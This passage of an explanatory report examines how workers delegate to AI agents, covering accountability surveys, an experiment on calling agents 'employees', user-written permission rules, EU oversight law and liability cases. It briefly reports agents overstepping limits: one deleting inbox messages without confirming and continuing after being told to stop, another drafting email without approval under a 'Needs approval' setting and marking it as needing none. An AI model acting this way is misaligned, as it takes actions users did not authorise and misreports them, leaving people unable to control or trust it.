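The 33% also combines people who believe that nobody is responsible for the agent's mistakes with people who don't know who is responsible, and these groups might behave very differently. The first group has little to fear from mistakes, while people in the second may suspect that they will be held responsible. Another 22% of the combined sample named the end user, 20% the IT team and 9% the person who created the agent. Under the cost model, the 22% have the most reason to check the agent's work or delegate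 less, even though they have a clear answer about who is responsible.

Reports of the survey also differ on whether the 27% is work that people already give to agents (The AI Economy) or work that they *would* delegate today (HR Dive). About 23% of the combined sample didn't use agents, so at least some people may have answered hypothetically. The expected rise to 43% suggests that unclear accountability isn't making people plan to avoid agents, but they may have been counting on better agents or clearer rules. Hoffman told The AI Economy that the combination of low trust and high expected delegation surprised him most.

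He also offered an explanation for hesitation that doesn't depend on blame. Workers were happy to delegate administration but not work that represented them, such as creative and strategic tasks, and they did not want agents to handle their relationships. They preferred to use agents for taking meeting notes (43%), organising documents (31%) and scheduling meetings (27%). People may choose such tasks because mistakes in them do little harm, because they find them boring, or both.

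On 25 September 2025, the day it released the survey, Asana (2025) announced its own agents, called AI Teammates, and promised "built-in transparency and accountability". People's answers may still be accurate, but the company had a reason to present accountability as the obstacle because it was offering a solution.

Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025) reports that 33% of the organisations it calls "AI Scalers", which redesign their work around AI, have clear agreements about which tasks belong to people and which to AI, compared with 13% of other organisations. Clear agreements might make people more willing to delegate. But organisations that use AI heavily also have more need for such agreements, and probably more staff to write them.

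### Other evidence of holding back

Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents* describes a survey of 2,132 workers in Australia and New Zealand that the company, which sells AI agents, ran with the pollster YouGov. The most common top concern about using AI autonomously was a lack of accountability for its mistakes, named by 38%. But Salesforce reports that 37% were already delegating specific tasks to agents. These figures don't show how much the two groups overlap.

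BSI, a standards and certification company, found limited evidence in July 2026 that organisations consistently had clear owners for AI. In August, it said responsibility for AI strategy, risk and oversight was spread across roles in most organisations. If that is right, many workers are in the situation the two predictions describe, but BSI's findings don't show how they respond to it.

Independent research comes closer to the question but does not address it directly. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning on 199 company founders. Some founders received optimistic information about AI's performance and others pessimistic information. The optimistic information raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let AI work alone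 by about 4. Even so, founders with similar estimates differed widely in what they would delegate.

Those two findings are compatible. A founder who learns that AI is better than she thought may delegate a little more, while still delegating far less than another founder with the same opinion of it. Something other than expected performance must explain the difference between the two founders. Fear of blame could explain it, but so could pride in the work, a liking for control, or different views of how serious an error would be. Founders are also unusual because they have no boss and often own much of what they could lose.

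Some of the product managers at Microsoft gave accountability as a reason for keeping tasks. But they knew they would be held responsible, since the work would go out under their own names. Their accounts suggest that people hand over less when they know they will take the blame, but don't show whether people also do so when accountability is unclear.

### An AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee

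Asana advises companies to treat agents "like teammates, not tools". In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by examining whether managers review work differently when they think it comes from an AI employee, meaning an agent that an organisation has given a standard role of its own.

Wiles and colleagues describe an agent much like the accounts manager's. A finance department calls it Heath Ledger, lists it on the team's workflow chart and gives it a job description and monthly performance reviews. A human manager still has to approve each payment. The researchers suspected that the manager would treat a tool's output as her own work and an AI employee's output as somebody else's.

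Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources, most of them in the US. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of them completed an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

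Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Finance managers received budgets and human resources managers received job descriptions. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but the managers read one of three introductions, assigned at random:

- They had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool that they had recently started using.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
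- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. He or she had also reported to them for six months and appeared on the chart.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of a manager's flags that were real errors, and *recall*, the share of real errors that she flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, her precision is 0.7, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 score is 0.47. Flagging everything wouldn't raise her F1 score much, because her precision would fall.

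Managers could then request a further review by somebody else, and nearly all did when it was free. In a second version, managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leaders and others.

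The table shows how results for the "AI employee" label differed from those for the "AI tool" label, with the "AI tool" averages in brackets.

| | All managers | Firms without agents on charts | Firms with agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 × 100) | −0.4 (48) | +1.5 (49) | −6.9 (44) |
| Requested further review when it could cost them, percentage points | +2.6 (46) | −3.1 (45) | +22.1 (50) |
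| Accountability assigned to themselves, points | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
| Accountability assigned to the AI, points | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

Wiles and colleagues found no significant average effect on any of their main outcomes. The label had an effect only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organization charts. In that subgroup, accuracy fell by 16% (6.9 points from 44) and requests for further review rose by 44% (22.1 points from 50). The accountability assigned to the manager fell by about nine points, and the accountability assigned to the AI rose by about eight.

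The lower accuracy is consistent with the second prediction. If exposure changes in proportion to the accountability people accept, a manager whose exposure would have been 0.55 with the tool has an exposure of 0.45 with the AI employee, and she stops checking. But the experiment can't confirm this. The managers divided the accountability points after reviewing the documents, so some may have given the AI more points because they knew they had done a poor job. The F1 score also doesn't show how hard they tried, since it only measures how well they reviewed.

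The results for the human label help rule out a simpler explanation, that people check any subordinate's work less closely than their own. In the firms with agents on their organizational charts, managers who thought Alex was human scored 5.2 points higher than those with the AI tool and asked for further review less often. Managers in these firms evidently did not treat ALEX-3 as they would a junior colleague.

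One manager interviewed by Wiles and colleagues said of the AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human". But an AI can't face consequences such as losing a bonus. The researchers call the difference between who seems responsible and who can face consequences an *accountability wedge*. If the same manager approved payments made by an AI agent named Heath Ledger, she might feel that a double payment was Heath's mistake until the finance director asked her about it.

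### What the label did not change

The "AI employee" label did not significantly change how much authority managers would give the AI. Their options ranged from full autonomy to no use at all. With the "AI tool" label, about 42% would let the AI make at least some decisions without human intervention. The figure was about six points higher with the "AI employee" label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label also did not affect whether managers would rather spend money on improving the AI or on hiring people.

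The question could detect a difference, since managers who thought a human had drafted the documents were 23 points more likely to favour giving such an assistant authority to make decisions.

The experiment does not support the part of the second prediction about handing over more. It wasn't a strong test of that part, because the managers received documents that were already drafted. They could recommend how much authority an AI should have in future, but they could not choose whether to delegate the current task.

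### How certain the subgroup result is

Wiles and colleagues do not state how many managers were in the subgroup. If it made up 23% of the 813, as in the larger survey, it had about 187 members, or roughly 62 per label. Only 713 managers have accuracy scores, so the subgroup's accuracy comparison probably includes about 55 people per label.

The paper's charts show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so exclude zero more easily. Readers can compare the two using the paper's standard errors. The table below shows how much more the "AI employee" label changed each result in firms that list AI agents on their organization charts than in other firms.

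| | Difference between the two kinds of firm | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1 × 100) | −8.4 | −14.8 to −2.0 | −16.0 to −0.8 |
| Requests for further review | +25.1 | 10.8 to 39.4 | 8.0 to 42.2 |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | −9.8 | −18.5 to −1.2 | −20.1 to 0.4 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +6.7 | 0.5 to 13.0 | −0.7 to 14.2 |
| Would give the AI authority to decide | −0.6 | −17.2 to 16.0 | −20.4 to 19.2 |

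The increase in requests for review is fairly certain. The drop in accuracy only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the two shifts in accountability don't pass it. The result in the last row is the least certain. The experiment makes a large effect on authority unlikely across all managers, but the effect in the subgroup could be substantial in either direction.

Wiles and colleagues think these managers reacted to the label because "AI employee" is a credible category only to people who already see agents on their organization charts. They assigned the labels at random, so the label probably did cause the differences within this subgroup. But they could not randomize which firms put agents on their charts. The firms that had done so were larger and encouraged AI use more, and their respondents included more ordinary managers (43%, compared with 30% elsewhere)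 and fewer executives.

Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily use of AI, working in the technology industry or working for a large firm could produce the same pattern, and none did. They don't report a similar check for seniority, which could affect requests for review because a middle manager usually has somebody to pass a document to and a chief financial officer may not. They registered their outcomes in advance but don't say whether they also chose this split of the firms in advance. A researcher who tries enough splits will usually find one that looks significant.

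The introductions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the AI tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves and were new to the tool, while those in the AI employee group read that they had supervised ALEX-3 for six months. Six months of apparently acceptable work is a reason to check less, whatever the system is called. But this difference can't easily explain why managers in only one kind of firm reacted, unless they found the six months easier to believe.

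### Whether asking for another review means passing the buck

Wiles interprets the extra requests for review as managers avoiding the work. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she told Human Resources Director in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The results also allow a kinder interpretation, that asking for help was the right decision for many of these managers. Anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors earned tickets by asking. In firms with agents on their charts, managers with the "AI tool" label caught only 37% of the errors on average, and those with the "AI employee" label caught about seven percentage points fewer.

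The paper's measure of good escalation supports this. It counts a decision as right if a manager requested a review after doing badly or declined one after doing well. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label raised the share of right decisions from roughly 51% to 68%. These managers found fewer errors but were more likely to send on documents that needed further review.

Whether that is good for the company depends on the second reviewer. Suppose 100 forecasts contain errors. If a manager catches 44 and passes none on, 56 get through. If she catches 37 and sends half of the rest to a colleague who catches 80% of those, about 38 get through, but the company pays for two reviews. If the colleague assumes that the manager has already checked and approves everything, 63 get through.

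More requests for review could also fit the first prediction, since a worker who fears blame might want a second opinion. But fear is a less likely motive here because managers in the subgroup accepted less accountability when they saw the "AI employee" label. The requests alone don't show whether a manager was worried or thought the work was no longer her job.

### Reports that left out the subgroup

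Several accounts of the experiment give the subgroup's results as if they applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard, Hsu and Krayer, reports that the employee label led people to find 18% fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers. Kropp, Bedard and Hsu also worked on the paper. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, reports the effects without mentioning that most managers showed none. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* limits the 16% drop in accuracy to firms with agents on their org charts but presents the 44% rise in requests as general.

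Rogelberg does the same with the finding that people blame AI "employees" more. The article also reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about losing their jobs and trusted their employers' plans for AI 10% less. In the March paper, the label had no significant effect on worries about jobs. Managers did report more insecurity and less trust if their own leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee, but the article may have confused this survey correlation with an effect of the label. Krass states clearly in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that differences were insignificant overall and large in the subgroup.

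The 18% and the 16% probably measure different things. The 16% is the fall in the F1 score, which also reflects false alarms. "Fewer errors" sounds like recall, which fell by 7.1 points from 37 in the subgroup, or about 19%. A slightly different version of the data or analysis could give 18%. A later version of the paper appeared in July 2026 with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to Human Resources Director, it still reports 16%, and only for the roughly 23% of managers whose organisations list agents on their charts.

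The omission matters to a company deciding what to call its agent, because the general version implies that any firm could expect worse reviews as soon as it named an agent. The published results give a firm that has never put agents on its charts little reason to expect an immediate effect. The firm might see one later if its managers come to take the idea seriously, but the experiment didn't follow any firm through that change.

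### Why checking and authority need separate measures

Managers' willingness to give an AI authority and how carefully they check its work can change independently. In the Wiles experiment, the "human employee" label raised the share of managers who would grant authority by 23 percentage points without lowering average accuracy. The "AI employee" label lowered accuracy in one subgroup but did not detectably change willingness to grant authority, so measuring only that willingness would have missed the label's effect.

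Other studies suggest that authority has several parts. Wheeler and colleagues found that people distinguished between how much of a task an AI should carry out, how far it should take the lead and who should make the final decision. A worker could let an agent prepare every payment and still insist on approving each one. Her employer's usage records would show complete delegation, even though she had kept all the formal authority. They also wouldn't show whether she read the payments before approving them.

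People who delegate more may also check less. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, those who gave coding agents more autonomy often scrutinized the agents' actions less before approving them. A single measure of "reliance" would work well enough for these developers, but it would fail for the 100 managers whose company stopped saying who answers for the forecast, because 20 of them stopped delegating and another 20 stopped checking.

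A company that counted only the forecasts its agent prepared would see the number fall from 100 to 80 and might conclude that its staff had become too cautious. If it then reassured everyone that nobody would lose their job over the agent's mistakes, the 20 people who had stopped delegating might start again, but the 20 who had stopped checking its forecasts would have even less reason to check them.

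## Which rules and boundaries improve delegation

A company that wants its staff to delegate sensibly can change who answers for an AI agent, what the agent may do, or how people check its work. Researchers have tested some of these changes, with mixed results. Others are widely recommended but seem to be untested. The law also imposes requirements, although the European Union's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027.

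### A named owner for each agent

A company can name one person to answer for each agent. That person would decide what the agent may do, track its errors and switch it off if necessary. Staff would know whom to tell about a mistake, and nobody could assume that somebody else was watching the agent.

Companies are often advised to assign clear decision rights before AI agents go live. *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a report by the consultancy Accenture and the Wharton School that urges companies to do this and suggests a new executive role, the chief agentic resources officer. These are recommendations rather than findings, and nobody seems to have compared similar teams with and without named owners, so the effect on errors is unknown.

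In the cost model, people delegate and check only while their exposure stays within a certain range, and naming an owner can push them out of it. If the company names the accounts manager and she feels certain she would lose her job over an error, she goes back to preparing the cash forecast herself. If it names an engineer instead, she may stop checking. To keep her checking, the company would have to set the penalty as well as name the owner, so that her exposure stays between 0.5 and 8.

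An agent's named owner may also have no real control over it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. If the person on the chart can't change the agent's settings or pause it, the company has mainly chosen whom to blame, a situation Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Written limits on what the agent may do

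Written limits settle some decisions before the agent starts work. The company could bar its invoice agent from paying any bank account it has not paid before. If software enforces this limit, it holds no matter how busy the manager is. A limit that exists only as an instruction to the agent is weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and continued after she told it to stop.

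In August 2026, Yan, who wrote that paper, tested whether ordinary users can write useful limits. The experiment had 113 participants in the US, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride, were required by the user's goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

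Yan compared three permission schemes:

- **Approving every action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Automated review.** An AI model let eight required actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested.
- **The participant's own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

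| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. It was 14.5 points lower than with automated review, but that difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

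The rules failed mainly because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 unrequested actions in this group, and 148 went ahead, 133 with participants' explicit approval and only 15 automatically under an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, a participant had earlier said the assistant should never do such a thing but then chose "ask" as the rule. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

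More of the actions went ahead overall when participants had their own rules. For example, 17 of the 35 participants with rules (49%) let the assistant read their bank transactions, including two whose "allow" rule did so automatically, compared with 12 of the 34 (35%) who were asked to approve every action. This overall difference can't be explained by the fact that the assistant asked only people who had chosen "ask", though that may have raised the approval rate, since those who most disliked an action may have chosen "never". Yan could not determine why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the danger.

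Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome. Among people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although the task did not mention a call. An accounts manager might be glad if her agent asked a supplier about a missing order number. The experiment measured whether people held the assistant to its assigned task, which is not quite the same as preventing harm.

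The experiment had other weaknesses. Participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes' work and could lose no real money or data. Assignment was not fully random because Yan put all the last recruits in the group with rules, but the gap was slightly larger among people recruited earlier. The three schemes also differed in several ways, so the results don't show that writing rules made people careless.

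The experiment showed that "ask" is a poor substitute for a limit. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both actions that used such information without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They could not know in advance what the rule would block, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 required actions. A company has an advantage because it can look at a year of past payments before deciding which ones its agent should never make.

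People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so asking staff whether the permission system worked would not have shown a company which scheme blocked more.

### What current products allow

Users can set only the limits a product offers. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most either sent frequent permission requests or used automated review that users could barely see or control.

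| Product | How users control it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Asks for access to folders | Users could not withdraw access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asks before every action that needs permission | Users could not approve anything in advance |
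| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It could open Gmail there without permission |
| Codex | Asks by default, with optional automated review | Automated review applied to every tool or none |

In the first case, Claude created an email draft without asking and marked the action as needing no approval. An unsent draft does little harm, so not asking may have been sensible. But the user had chosen "Needs approval" and had no reason to think that an AI model would sometimes decide whether approval was needed. Michael and Roesner reported the behaviour to Anthropic in July, and products change quickly, so some of these problems may no longer exist.

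They also reviewed 21 research proposals that let users set permissions. Twelve reduced the effort of setting them, 12 enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement, and 11 defined them in a precise formal language. None fully did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. An accounts manager needs that option because a supplier she trusts may later change owners.

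Plain-language limits are also hard to enforce. Yan built a system that used an AI model to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### Approval only for costly or irreversible actions

An agent that asks for approval of every action wastes most of its requests on routine work. The company could have it ask only about actions that would be expensive or impossible to reverse. Suppose a 30-second check of a payment costs €0.25 in wages, 0.5% of payments are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. Checking is worthwhile for payments above €62.50, because 0.5% × 80% × €62.50 is €0.25. If the company can recover 90% of any wrong payment, it loses a tenth as much, and the threshold rises to €625.

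Automated review saves time, but it may not make people more careful with the requests that remain. In Yan's experiment, participants with automated review saw 10 requests instead of 18. Seven of the 10 were for actions they hadn't asked for, and they approved these slightly more often than people who saw all 18 requests did. The difference could be due to chance, and 18 requests are too few to tire anyone much.

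The threshold can also miss harm that builds up. An agent that overpays 500 suppliers by €50 each costs the company €25,000 without any single overpayment reaching €62.50. Ordinary steps can also combine into something dangerous, as with the invoice data sent to the auditor in Hossain and colleagues' example. A weekly check of a random sample of small payments would help with the overpayments, but it would do little about the invoice data, which would already have left the company.

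Someone also has to decide which actions count as costly. In Yan's experiment, the AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an automated reviewer misses one. In a stress test that Yan cites, automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

### Previews and undo

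A preview shows what an action will do before the agent takes it. The invoice agent might display the supplier, the amount, the matching order and the company's bank balance afterwards. The best evidence for previews comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people with more information approved fewer unsafe requests but took longer over each one. Previews are only as accurate as the software that predicts the effects.

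With undo, nobody has to spot the mistake in advance. It works well for editing files but poorly for sending emails, which people may read within seconds. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, and an option to undo it afterwards. The experiment did not test this design.

With a countdown, the agent goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. If the accounts manager is in a meeting when a payment's 60 seconds run out, the agent pays. A longer delay gives her more chance to notice but keeps suppliers waiting, and even a week is too short to catch a duplicate payment that nobody discovers until the supplier's annual statement arrives. People might also check less because they expect to be able to undo mistakes. That would be reasonable for a renamed file, but not for a payment to a fraudster who empties the account the same day.

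### A second reviewer

If two people each catch 80% of an agent's errors and work independently, together they miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other, the first may catch 60% and the second 30% of the rest, so together they miss 28%. The company would then pay for two reviews and miss more errors than with one careful person, who would miss 20%.

In the simulated flights, a second crew member did not detectably reduce either kind of error, which gives little support for simply adding a person. A second opinion is probably more useful when the reviewer forms it before seeing the first. The company could hide the manager's decision from her colleague until he has made his own, then compare the two. He couldn't copy her answer, but the same wrong purchase order could still mislead them both.

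Reviewing everything twice would be expensive, so an organization could require a second review only above a certain amount, or when the first reviewer overrules the agent. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overruling an algorithm, and calls for research on whether this helps. The requirement could easily give people a reason to accept bad advice if overruling the agent means filling out a form and talking to their boss, while accepting its advice takes one click.

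### Training and time to check

Training on typical errors has some experimental support, but in the flight simulator it reduced only commission errors, and trained crews still followed many wrong instructions. The training should probably cover the specific agent people use. If the accounts manager learns only that AI systems can be wrong, they won't know to look twice at credit notes in foreign currencies. Such training also goes out of date, because a new version of the agent may have different weaknesses.

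Training can't help much if the manager still has 300 payments due by five o'clock. Her employer could give her more time, send her fewer payments or accept that she will check only some of them. If it does none of these, a notice that she is responsible is unlikely to help. The notice in the personnel selection experiment did not significantly increase checking, even without such a workload.

Setting aside time to check an AI's work is sensible advice, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists time, mental effort and the frequency of interventions among the factors that determine whether a person can realistically step in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that people who oversee AI need lasting motivation and attention, which depend on how their employer designs the job. Neither shows that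 people given a protected hour catch more errors than colleagues without one. A manager may also spend the hour on email, or stop concentrating after 200 correct payments in a row.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, manages workers or scores people for credit. An agent that only pays suppliers probably does not count as high-risk.

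Article 14 deals mainly with the system's provider, usually the company that develops it. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments in force by 27 July 2026, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
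- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

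The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

On paper, those duties cover most of what a reviewer needs. But neither article specifies how many cases a person may review in an hour or what share of errors they should catch. A regulator or court could interpret "necessary support" to include enough time.

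The rule on automation bias is especially hard to apply. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the manager has 30 or 300 decisions to review in a morning.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules:

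| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The rules don't apply to companies' existing systems unless their design changes significantly after those dates. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

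One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies to AI in general. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who use AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This change is more relevant to the accounts manager because the duty covers her invoice agent as well as high-risk systems.

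### Knowing who is liable and being able to prevent the error

Courts have readily held somebody other than the AI liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that the customer could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

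That was a small claim, and the decision does not bind other courts. It settled only what the airline owed its customer, so Air Canada could still have blamed the employee who looked after the chatbot, the vendor, or nobody.

A professional who signs the work can be personally liable for it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI tools to check it, but had not read the final text before filing. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It also refused to award costs to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the false citations.

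The Californian lawyer was clearly liable, and he could have prevented the error by looking up the cases. The manager with 300 payments may be just as clearly liable for a wrong payment that they had no realistic chance of finding. Rules that name a responsible person don't help that person find errors, and they can waste money if they require checks that don't work.

Suppose the manager can see so little of how the agent made its forecast that her check catches 30% of errors instead of 80%. Checking still costs €20 but reduces the expected loss only from €50 to €35, so the company pays €55 with the check and €50 without it. If the director now raises her exposure from 1 to 2, she starts checking, because checking costs her €90 and not checking costs her €100. The added accountability leads her to make a check that leaves the company €5 worse off. The company would do better to show her the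 agent's sources, so that her check catches more errors.

### Can people oversee these systems at all?

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. The argument draws on 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents about algorithms in government, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It has three steps:

1. People are bad at the job. They tend to defer to the algorithm, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. Explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations.
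2. The promise of oversight reassures the public and politicians anyway, so agencies adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have rejected.
3. When something goes wrong, leaders and vendors can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

For the second step, Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some decisions, and when it does, a judge's discretion may not correct its mistakes.

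The third step resembles Elish's crumple zone. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The investigators probably deserved some of the blame, but the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The best reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four: the person must be able to change the outcome, know when and how to do so, be in a fit state to act, and want to prevent the harm. The accounts manager can refuse any payment, but with 300 due by five o'clock she can't know which to refuse. Giving her fewer payments and better information would address that. Hossain and colleagues' results support this reply, although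 people using the best design still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That seems right for predicting reoffending, because no official can look up what a defendant will do next year. It is wrong for an invoice, which a manager can check against the purchase order in a few seconds. Many of the tasks that workers delegate to agents fall between these two, such as writing a product specification that only someone who knows the customers can judge.

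The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but leaves open by how much. As an alternative, Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned human checks work. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm.

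A company could apply the first half of this to its invoice agent without any new law. Before the agent goes live, the company could plant 50 wrong payments among a normal week's work and count how many the manager stops. Her approval is a real safeguard if she stops 45, but if she stops only 10, the company needs to change the agent, the screen or her workload, and it has little right to blame her for the 40 she missed.
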